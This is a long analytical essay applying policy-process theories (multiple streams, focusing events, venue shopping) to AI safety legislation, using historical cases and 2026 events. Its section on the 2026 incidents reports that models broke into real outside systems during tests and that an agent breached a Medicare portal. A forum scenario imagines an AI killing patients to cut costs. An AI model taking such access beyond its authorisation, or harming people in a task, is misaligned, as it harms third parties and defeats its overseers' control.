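Kingdon wrote mainly about how proposals reach the agenda, but many proposals that get there go no further. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) therefore divided coupling into agenda coupling and decision coupling. In agenda coupling, a policy entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem and gets officials to consider it seriously. In decision coupling, an elected politician with some authority, whom they call a political entrepreneur, tries to assemble a majority. They list the usual tools for this as package deals, concessions and manipulation.

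The distinction between agenda coupling and decision coupling helps explain how reframed proposals lose their content. During agenda coupling, a proposal may acquire a new stated purpose while its duties stay the same. The duties are most at risk during decision coupling, when the person in charge is often someone who never shared the original concern and still needs votes to pass the proposal. Idaho's bill on pretrial risk software lost its bias requirement at this stage.

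Signé describes a revision of the model by Øvald (2024), who thinks agenda coupling produces even less than Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer supposed. It produces only a commitment to act, and the completed proposal comes later. If Øvald is right, an advocate who gets a party leader to promise action on AI and children hasn't yet secured a specific duty for any company.

Some entrepreneurs try to control the later stage too. Signé summarises research by Johannesson and Qvist (2020), who revisited the garbage can model and identified three ways to do this. Organisers can restrict who takes part, direct attention away from a controversial detail, or present a proposal in steps so that officials have agreed to much of it before they see the whole. These tactics may work, but they hurt a safety advocate if legislators later feel tricked.

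### Mass transit: one remedy for three problems

Kingdon's best-known example of a solution that advocates attached to one problem after another is federal support for urban mass transit. They first presented buses and trains as a way to relieve traffic congestion, and in 1964 Congress began giving cities substantial grants for equipment and construction. Around 1970 the environmental movement made air pollution a national issue, and the advocates pointed out that people who left their cars at home would produce less exhaust. After the oil embargo of 1973, they said that mass transit would save fuel. A 1974 law gave cities more money and for the first time let them spend federal grants on operating costs.

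Reframing worked here about as well as the advocates could hope. They wanted federal money for transit and got it by presenting transit as a solution to three different problems. One reason is that transit fitted each problem fairly well. A full bus takes up less road, emits less per passenger and burns less fuel than forty cars, so nobody had to redesign the programme when the argument changed. The advocates also included mayors and transit operators, who had worked on the proposal for years and were present whenever Congress took it up.

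Kingdon told the story to illustrate a pattern, and it shouldn't be treated as more than an illustration. Private bus and rail companies were failing in many cities, and mayors would have wanted federal money whatever the current problem was. It's hard to know how much the successive arguments added to that steady demand.

### The nuclear freeze and missile defence

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A mass movement adopted it as its programme. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on one that year.

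In a televised address on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative cost around $30 billion over the next decade. Reagan had adopted the nuclear freeze movement's moral argument, that nobody should have to live under the threat of annihilation, and attached it to a research programme for new military technology. Most freeze campaigners saw the programme as another round of the arms race.

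If the movement caused the programme, this is an extreme case of a campaign producing a remedy its supporters opposed. Historians disagree about whether it did. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), stresses domestic politics. The administration was losing public support for its nuclear policy, and a promise of protection gave Reagan an answer to the freeze. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades and saw missile defence as a way to do it. Donald Baucom, in *The Origins of SDI* (1992), gives more weight to a military impasse. Congress had refused to pay for production of the MX, a large new missile, because nobody had found a convincing way to protect it from a Soviet first strike, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had begun to look at defences instead.

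The freeze movement didn't create the solution. Reagan's adviser Martin Anderson proposed missile defence in a campaign memo in August 1979, before Forsberg's appeal. Daniel Graham, a retired general, and the physicist Edward Teller were promoting their own schemes by 1982. The movement could still have affected how Reagan presented the idea and when, since he had been president for two years before he made the speech. Its effect on the timing is hard to settle, because the movement was one reason Congress had become reluctant to pay for new missiles. FitzGerald's and Baucom's explanations therefore overlap.

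The freeze campaigners had a simple and popular proposal, but the administration would not accept it because it thought a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage. The campaigners had helped make nuclear danger a problem the president had to address, but he could choose which solution to attach to it. Transit advocates never had this difficulty, because officials who worried about congestion or fuel had no strong objection to buses.

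Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits antinuclear campaigners with pushing Reagan towards the arms-control agreements of his second term. If he is right, the movement got a remedy it opposed in 1983 and, later, some of what it wanted.

### AI companies in all three streams

Kingdon's framework assumes that the main participants differ from stream to stream. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* that this no longer holds for AI, because the largest technology companies now act in all three.

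According to a poster by Khanal and colleagues, the companies work in the problem stream by hiring leading researchers, funding university work and owning platforms through which people get their news. This gives them some influence over which problems experts and the public notice. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government.

In the policy stream, these companies influence which proposals pass the survival tests. A government that wants to solve a social problem with technology will find it cheaper and more practical to use a system that runs on a company's existing servers than to build one. Because the company owns the infrastructure, its proposals look feasible. Khanal and colleagues conclude that the streams lose their independence and power becomes concentrated in private hands.

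*Interest groups in multiple streams* (2015) had already argued, from cases on German labour policy and European chemicals regulation, that interest groups could take part in all the streams under some conditions. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal and colleagues go further and describe an actor that is prominent in every stream, at every stage from agenda to implementation, and in many policy areas at once. They call this an ideal type, a deliberately pure description that real companies only approximate, and they accept that institutions and politics limit what the companies achieve. Araz Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore, in *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* (2026), that he and his co-authors had expected more clashes between governments and the companies. They found something closer to "symbiosis", although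 he thinks a public backlash can still stop a company from getting its way.

This work is mostly theory with illustrations. It shows that companies are active in many places, but not that they changed a particular law. The same caution applies to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which draws on research and media reports to identify 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their interests. The argument also fits some AI companies better than others. Google owns the dominant search engine and a very large cloud business, but Anthropic has no search engine or social network to influence the news through.

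Still, the point about feasibility applies to frontier developers, which already run tests for dangerous capabilities and publish safety policies. An official who needs a workable rule quickly can require all companies to do what the leading ones do now, and can be fairly sure that the rule is feasible and affordable. This could be good for safety if current practice is good. It also means that developers have helped define what counts as a reasonable remedy before any legislature has discussed one.

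Company leaders have also acted as problem brokers, most clearly when several of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. When Anthropic circulated its draft bill in 2026, it was working in the policy and politics streams at once. People at a company can do all of this sincerely, but when the same organisation describes the danger and drafts the law, fewer outsiders may be able to say that the law doesn't match the danger.

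### Can anyone test the framework?

Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong if timing, luck and a skilful individual can explain any result after the fact. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn that scholars who rely on metaphors risk mistaking them for models. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most studies applying the framework engaged only superficially with wider policy theory. Cairney (2017) thought the flexibility that made Kingdon's ideas popular was also their weakness.

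Scholars have since tried to define more precisely what counts as evidence. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) proposed turning the streams metaphor into something researchers could measure. According to Signé's summary of the version published in 2016, attention to a problem should depend on sudden changes in indicators, credible evidence that past policy failed, and focusing events. A proposal's chances should depend on its feasibility, values and cost. The politics should be easier when the governing party has a strong reputation on the issue and organised opposition is weak.

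In 2017 Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer stated a core hypothesis that the agenda is more likely to change if a policy window opens, all three streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They count the streams as ready when somebody has persuaded officials that the condition is a problem, at least one proposal has passed the survival tests, and an influential politician is willing to seek a majority for it. A researcher should be able to check each of these without knowing whether the agenda changed. In their 2022 article on autocracies, Herweg and colleagues derive further hypotheses, for example that problem brokers will more often raise problems that don't result from the government's own policies.

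Scholars have kept using the framework. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) identifies 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or the main chapters on the framework. Only 334 of them applied it, though the annual number rose from 19 to 59. The book acknowledges an earlier review's complaint that researchers shared a vocabulary but not definitions, and is partly an attempt to fix this.

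More studies of the framework don't necessarily test it better. Its core hypothesis is about likelihood, so a single case can't refute it. Researchers would need to compare successes with cases where conditions seemed right but nothing happened, and most study successes. Health, governance and the environment made up 65% of the applications that DeLeo and colleagues counted, and Schiff noted in 2023 that scholars had rarely applied the framework to technology policy. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, writes that the framework's garbage-can foundations have received less scrutiny than its later extensions, so the criticism by Bendor, Moe and Shotts is still relevant.

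The independence of the streams is an especially weak part of the framework. Herweg and colleagues treat it as a conceptual device, so the streams only have to behave as if they were separate. Khanal and colleagues could therefore be right about technology companies without anyone having to give up the framework. The claim that solutions often come before problems is easier to check, because proposals leave dated documents behind.

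### The prediction

If Kingdon was right, most remedies in AI laws will be older than the problems their sponsors say they solve. One could check a law by listing its main duties, finding the earliest bill, report or company policy that contained each one, and comparing those dates with the date the problem reached the agenda.

It is hard to decide what counts as the same remedy. Almost any rule has a precedent if it is described loosely enough. American companies, for example, have had to disclose information to investors since 1933. The comparison should therefore match specific duties on the same kind of company, such as a duty on frontier developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. The evidence would be even stronger if the same people had earlier promoted nearly the same text as the answer to a different problem. A law counts against the prediction if officials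 worked out its main duties only after the problem had their attention.

The prediction will sometimes conflict with the one drawn from Stone, that duties fall on whoever gets the blame. Suppose a chatbot harms a teenager and nearly everyone blames the company, but the only bill ready to pass would fund lessons about AI in schools. Kingdon's explanation fits better if the legislature passes that bill, and Stone's fits better if it spends a year writing new duties for the company.

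## Crises and policy windows

A proposal may be workable, affordable and acceptable to specialists and still wait for years because officials are busy with something else. Kingdon observed that a focusing event could end the wait, but he used the term for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) limited the term to disasters, which researchers can date, locate and compare.

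### Birkland's conditions

Birkland calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that worse may follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Officials and companies therefore have no chance to agree on an explanation before the public asks for one. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that one has to watch the agenda afterwards, for about two years in his own research, to learn how much attention an event drew.

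Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. They differed partly in whether anyone had organised around the problem beforehand. Seismologists and engineers argued for stronger buildings after each big earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates at the time, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments after them.

Visible harm and an obvious cause also helped. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Television viewers saw oiled birds and sea mammals in what they thought of as untouched wilderness, and they knew which ship and which company to blame. Congress passed an oil spill law in 1990, after failing for fourteen years to agree on one. Birkland found that after the spill, environmental groups testified more often and mentioned it by name, while oil companies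 testified less often and preferred to talk about spills in general.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted a reactor's fuel but did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Nuclear companies were more willing to testify than the oil companies because they could argue that the backup systems had worked. Birkland doubts the common belief that the accident ended the growth of American nuclear power, since Baumgartner and Jones had found that the industry's political support had collapsed by 1974.

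Many AI incidents so far have been more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez. If a model gets into somebody's computer system but does little damage, its developer can say the safeguards caught it in time.

### How the type of event narrows the remedies

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new oil tankers to have double hulls. After a tanker spill, legislators will ask shipping experts what to do, and those experts will recommend changes to ships. Reducing demand for oil would also reduce spills, but it would have seemed a strange response to a leaking tanker.

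Birkland originally thought that events narrowed the choice by teaching people what had gone wrong, so that fewer causal stories remained plausible. By 2019 he considered this incomplete at best. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and a lack of money for prevention, so the shooting had increased the number of explanations. Yet the laws Congress passed dealt with punishment, school security and programmes to reduce violence. Congress had the power to act in these areas, but it can't easily restrict what films and games contain, and it doesn't run schools.

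An event therefore seems to narrow the remedies less directly than Birkland first supposed. Many explanations circulate at first, but the event determines which officials have to respond, and those officials have only certain powers. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, officials would probably tighten controls on orders of synthetic DNA. If trading software caused a market crash, they would change the rules on trading. Either reform might be worth having, but neither would help much with a model that its own developer couldn't control.

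### Texts written before the crisis

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how AI safety advocates could prepare for a crisis, argues that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on earlier proposals, relationships and reputations. The essay bases this argument on three American laws, and the historical record broadly supports it, with some corrections.

The 2008 bank rescue began with a memo of options. Swagel (2009), then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, recalls writing it with his colleague Neel Kashkari after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. Brookings (2018) dates Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's request for such ideas to February. The memo went through more than a dozen versions and described four emergency options for the government: buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance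 risky mortgages. Swagel and Kashkari envisaged a $500 billion fund but saw no prospect that Congress would approve it. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, could ask for that much only by announcing that the financial system was about to collapse.

On 20 September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that requested $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and Congress passed an amended one on 3 October. Legislators had added an inspector general, an oversight panel and modest limits on executive pay, but the Treasury kept its broad authority to buy assets.

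Swagel's account doesn't support the claim in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the Treasury had drafted the three-page bill months before the crisis. The options dated from the spring, but the bill seems to have been written in a few hectic days in September. The Treasury also didn't stick to the option it had presented to Congress. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008) mentions reports on 9 October that the Treasury was considering buying stakes in banks, another option from the spring memo. Within a week, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on them. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) suggests designing any future programme in advance so that its terms reflect more thought and less politics, which implies that an options memo had not been enough.

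Congress moved even faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, found that the Senate passed a first anti-terrorism measure two days after the attacks, after about 30 minutes of debate. Senator Patrick Leahy, the only dissenter in that debate, wanted more time to study the measure. On 26 October, President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators much wider powers. According to Birkland, many and perhaps most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The Clinton administration had also asked for wider wiretapping powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

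The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks began work more than a year later. By then Congress had rewritten surveillance law through the PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. The hijackers had succeeded in part because they could take small weapons through airport checks and force their way into cockpits. Congress addressed both weaknesses in separate legislation. The PATRIOT Act had little to do with either, although its supporters argued that better surveillance might have exposed the plot.

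The third law followed the SolarWinds hack. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that spies, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had entered many organisations through an update to SolarWinds' software. No general federal law had required FireEye to report this. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber strategy, had recommended a national law on incident reporting nine months before FireEye's announcement. This was one of its more than 80 recommendations, and four of the commissioners were members of Congress.

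Another event behind this law, besides SolarWinds, was the May 2021 ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline carrying much of the East Coast's fuel. The rule on ransom payments fits that attack much better, because the SolarWinds spies never demanded a ransom. The commission's general idea came before the pipeline attack, which probably influenced the details.

In all three cases the prepared ideas came from people inside government, as *The Pre-Positioning Problem* acknowledges, so an outside group with a good draft can't count on the same success. The three cases also leave out crises after which nothing passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The harm was visible, the advocates were organised and senators from both parties had a bill on background checks, but the bill fell six votes short in the Senate.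 Having a prepared text may have more effect on what passes after a crisis than on whether anything passes.

### ChatGPT: a window without a disaster

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it harmed nobody and happened in no particular place. It was closer to what Kingdon called a symbol. Many people already had a vague sense that AI was improving, and now they could try it for themselves.

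The results depended a good deal on which proposals officials had ready. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so European legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a pending bill. The American government had no comparable bill. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

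Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had tried to do too much with this window. They were asking for rules on abilities that models didn't yet have, so they had to describe frightening possibilities. Officials in hurried meetings remembered those possibilities and forgot the caveats. When later evidence suggested that current models gave limited help with biological weapons, advocates who had stressed that danger lost credibility.

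The timing also made the politics harder. Companies would notice the paperwork at once, but nobody's life would visibly improve. Advocates gained allies with other motives, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which endorsed SB 1047, and opponents could use those alliances against them. The bill's opponents now knew one another and knew which arguments worked. Leicht thought advocates should have focused on building government institutes with technical expertise and saved binding rules for when the danger was easier to see.

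He concedes that his argument assumes AI will become more dangerous fairly smoothly, with some medium-sized harms along the way. If the danger jumps suddenly, there may not be a better window later. He also accepts that anyone who thought this was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

The best reply to Leicht is that a failed bill can do some of the softening up that Kingdon thought had to come before a window opened. Sponsors learn which clauses provoke lawsuits or vetoes, and legislative staff get used to the ideas. In California, the senator who wrote SB 1047 came back in 2025 with a narrower bill on transparency for frontier developers, and Newsom signed it. The institutes that Leicht preferred were also vulnerable to politics. The Trump administration renamed the American one in 2025 and dropped "safety" from its title. But the drawbacks he describes remain, because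 a failed bill leaves behind an organised opposition as well as a draft.

### The dispute over warning shots

Advocates often use the term "warning shot" for a smaller AI disaster that would alert people to a larger danger. Some of them hope for one, and others find that hope callous and mistaken.

In a debate on AI safety forums, one campaigner imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital suspects a power cut and another a faulty update, while some relatives suspect murder. In Birkland's terms, people can easily see the harm but not its cause. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. On the campaigner's view, people will recognise a warning only if somebody has already explained what such an event would mean.

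Another writer considers the idea of warning shots circular, because a warning shot does no terrible harm and anyone who doubts the danger can point that out. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, many people found it funny, and the company adjusted the software.

More hopeful participants reply that governments may act without a disaster, because an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, might kill the politicians who waited for it. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building them, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

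In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take a position between these views. They think that rivalry between the United States and China has made binding international rules on AI nearly impossible, and that a crisis might change this. But they write that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance", only governance of some kind, and that its quality depends largely on preparation.

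Wilkinson and colleagues examine the financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a procedure ready. By contrast, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 led to two treaties within five months, in part because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could bring both sides of the Cold War together. The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. Because it covers only famous crises, it can't show how often a crisis leads to no policy change.

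A serious incident could also speed up the competition to build stronger AI. This is most likely if people blame a foreign government, or are more impressed than frightened by what the model could do. Sputnik hurt nobody in 1957, but Americans saw it as proof that they were behind the Soviet Union. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which included student loans. Representative Carl Elliott, one of the act's sponsors, had wanted federal help for students for years. After an AI incident, people who want faster development could likewise promote proposals they had already drafted, as easily as safety advocates could.

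The same incident could lead one institution to adopt good policy, another to adopt any policy at all, and another to race harder. Preparation makes a useful law more likely, but it doesn't determine whom people will blame.

### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, since the harm was small and the government learned of it late. But it had a clear culprit and a victim that every Australian knows.

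By November the Australian government was planning tougher rules, and it could draw on an earlier proposal and an existing law. In September 2024 it had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, but it set them aside in late 2025. The law, in force since 2018, requires organisations to report serious data breaches. A breach is a reason to require faster reporting from AI companies. If ministers revive the guardrails instead, the earlier proposal will have influenced policy more than the details of the breach.

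Other incidents happened during companies' own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN (2026) reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems.

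These incidents came closer to loss of control than anything else that year, but the known victims were mostly companies, and the public had little reason to feel threatened. The developers also supplied much of the account of what went wrong. No government passed a law specifically in response to the incidents. The provision that best fits them is in one of the congressional drafts, and it would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Liability for unintended harm is an old principle of American law, so the remedy already existed, though applying it to AI agents was fairly new.

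Attacks by people using AI affected far more organisations. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns were targeting critical infrastructure.

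The immediate response was mostly warnings and familiar security advice. The British government had also already introduced a bill, in November 2025, that would bring more companies under cybersecurity rules and require them to report serious incidents quickly. One would expect this remedy when officials define an incident as a security failure, and it would place few obligations on the models' developers.

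The incidents also led to international measures. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended something similar in March.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Each of the three congressional proposals that Hashim and colleagues counted in early December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require:

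- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, even in its revised version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It contains the liability provision, and it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

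Anthropic's draft would have given the government less power. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

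The main ideas in the three proposals are older than the incidents. In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Placing evaluators inside companies resembles bank supervision, in which government examiners have long worked inside the largest American banks.

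This is some evidence for the reply to Leicht, because proposals from the first window came back in the second, but it is weaker evidence that incidents change policy. None of the three proposals was law by early December, and their sponsors could have reached similar conclusions from AI's general progress. The proposed limits on how fast capabilities grow also go well beyond what the year's break-ins alone would suggest.

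### The prediction

If Birkland and Kingdon are right, the measures governments adopt soon after an AI crisis will fit the type of event and reuse existing drafts. A data breach would lead mainly to rules on reporting and security, and a pathogen attack to rules on laboratories and DNA orders. Most of the main duties these measures impose would appear in a bill, official report or company policy that predates the event.

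To test this prediction fairly, a researcher would classify the event from the first official statements before reading the law. One part of the prediction could also be right while the other is wrong. If Congress responded to a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals by limiting how fast frontier developers could increase their models' capabilities, it would be reusing a draft from 2026, but the remedy would fit the event badly.

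## How the institution that takes up an issue shapes the result

Congress's response to the Columbine shooting reflected the powers it had, and another institution would have had different ones. People who keep losing in one institution therefore have a reason to take their case to another. This practice, called venue shopping, is central to the theory of policy change that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), using American nuclear power as a case study.

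### Nuclear power and its critics

In the 1950s a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. One joint committee of Congress supervised the agency. Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) lists the benefits people then associated with nuclear power, such as lower electricity bills, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. As long as most people saw the technology this way, it seemed sensible to leave the details to experts.

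In the late 1960s some nuclear scientists voiced doubts about safety, and environmentalists and local activists joined them. These critics had little chance of persuading the commission, but it held public hearings before licensing a plant, and they used the hearings to talk about accidents. Press coverage grew, and during the 1970s negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took an interest, and their hearings became more critical. Opponents also went to court under a 1969 law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, and judges applied it even to licensing decisions the commission had already made. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction.

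Baumgartner and Jones were mainly interested in how these steps reinforced one another. The changed image gave new institutions a reason to get involved. Once a court or committee took up the safety argument, the argument carried more weight, which changed the image again and drew in still more institutions. On this account, the critics could work on changing minds and changing venues together, because each helped with the other.

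The industry's decline had other causes besides its critics. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance, and many projects ran far over budget. These causes are hard to separate from the politics, since lawsuits and new safety rules also raised costs.

The new venues also changed what the critics argued about. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how consumer advocates went to state utility commissions, which regulate electricity companies, and attacked the economic case for nuclear plants. Utility commissions consider whether customers will pay too much, so people who feared a meltdown could get help there only by arguing about money.

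### Powers, staff and routines

Opponents of nuclear power also had a legal reason to make economic arguments. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the federal government, and courts strike down state laws that intrude on it. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011) reviews how courts have decided which laws do. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California's purpose was economic, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to close early, at its customers' expense.

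Many opponents had wanted a halt because they feared accidents, and they got it under another stated purpose. Vermont's legislators later tried something similar with an existing plant, Vermont Yankee, but lost in federal court in 2012 and on appeal in 2013. The judges concluded from the legislative record that the real motive was safety. Some legislators had talked openly about finding another word for safety. A reframed law can therefore fail in court if its sponsors leave evidence of their original motive.

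A venue is limited by more than its legal powers. Baumgartner and colleagues note that each one also has its own language and participants. Judges have to follow precedent and can act only when somebody sues. Agencies have career staff who know how to do certain things and may not want to do others.

American advocates of AI safety rules looked for a federal body to enforce them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was an obvious candidate because it had technical staff and had already written a framework for managing AI risks, but the advocates found that it did not want to be an enforcer. Its reluctance is understandable, since NIST is not a regulator, its AI framework is voluntary, and it develops standards together with the companies that will use them. Engineers at those companies may speak less freely to an institute that can fine their employer. Congress could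 give NIST the job anyway, but an agency that doesn't want to punish anybody would probably turn a binding rule into something close to advice.

The three federal proposals of December 2026 would instead create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, of which NIST is a part. This avoids relying on a reluctant agency but creates a different problem, because the department also promotes American technology exports. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* recounts that Congress split it into two agencies in 1974 on the grounds that promotion shouldn't compromise safety regulation.

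### How advocates pick a venue

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied how Canadian forest campaigners took their cause abroad and found that they often experimented, with less calculation than the term "venue shopping" suggests. They chose venues that suited their organisation's needs and identity as well as its policy goals. Sometimes they moved because their understanding of the problem had changed. For example, a group that begins to see logging as a problem of foreign demand for timber has a reason to approach foreign buyers, whatever its chances at home.

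Ley and Weber (2015), in *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*, summarise Pralle as saying that groups develop preferences for certain venues and so miss opportunities in others. Their own research is more hopeful. They interviewed 35 people about campaigns in Washington State and Idaho against farmers who burned their fields after harvest, which sent smoke into nearby cities. Both campaigns wanted clean air but used different venues. The Idaho group had about 400 members in a thinly populated part of the state and faced well-organised farmers, so it went to court. The Washington campaigners first tried negotiating with the other side, then turned to local government and a state agency.

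Ley and Weber conclude that new groups choose a venue by weighing their own resources, their opponents' resources and how open the venue is to them. Lawyers are most useful in court, political allies in a legislature and scientific evidence in an agency. Groups get some of these judgements wrong, but they learn and try again. But both campaigns ended in tighter rules on burning, so the research can't show how often groups persist with a bad choice.

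AI safety groups employ many technical researchers, who may be more comfortable with an expert institute than at a hearing on consumer law. If Pralle is right, some of them will keep going back to the institute even after it has told them it doesn't enforce anything.

### Subsystem shopping in the states

Advocates can also move an issue to a different policy area within the same institution. A state legislature can treat a bill on facial recognition as a policing, education or privacy issue, and each area has its own experts and long-running disputes. Jacobson and colleagues call the choice among them subsystem shopping. They were trying to explain why early state AI laws often had support from both parties, and what might end that support.

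They began by emailing a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. In all, 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas answered. Respondents may well have been more interested in AI than their colleagues were.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. About 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI now, and 73% thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties disagreed more when asked about a specific policy tool or use of AI. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, though the figures for self-driving cars were close, at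 28% and 31%. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so small differences between the parties mean very little.

Jacobson and colleagues studied four cases of AI regulation that legislatures enacted between 2019 and 2022. They examined four possible triggers of party conflict: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the participants and the subsystem.

An Illinois law on AI in job interviews shows the effect of the first two. In 2019 legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and get their consent. The stated problem was privacy and transparency. Two years later an amendment shifted the subject to racial bias and required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. Although the amendment had no enforcement provisions, a small group of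 Republicans voted against it.

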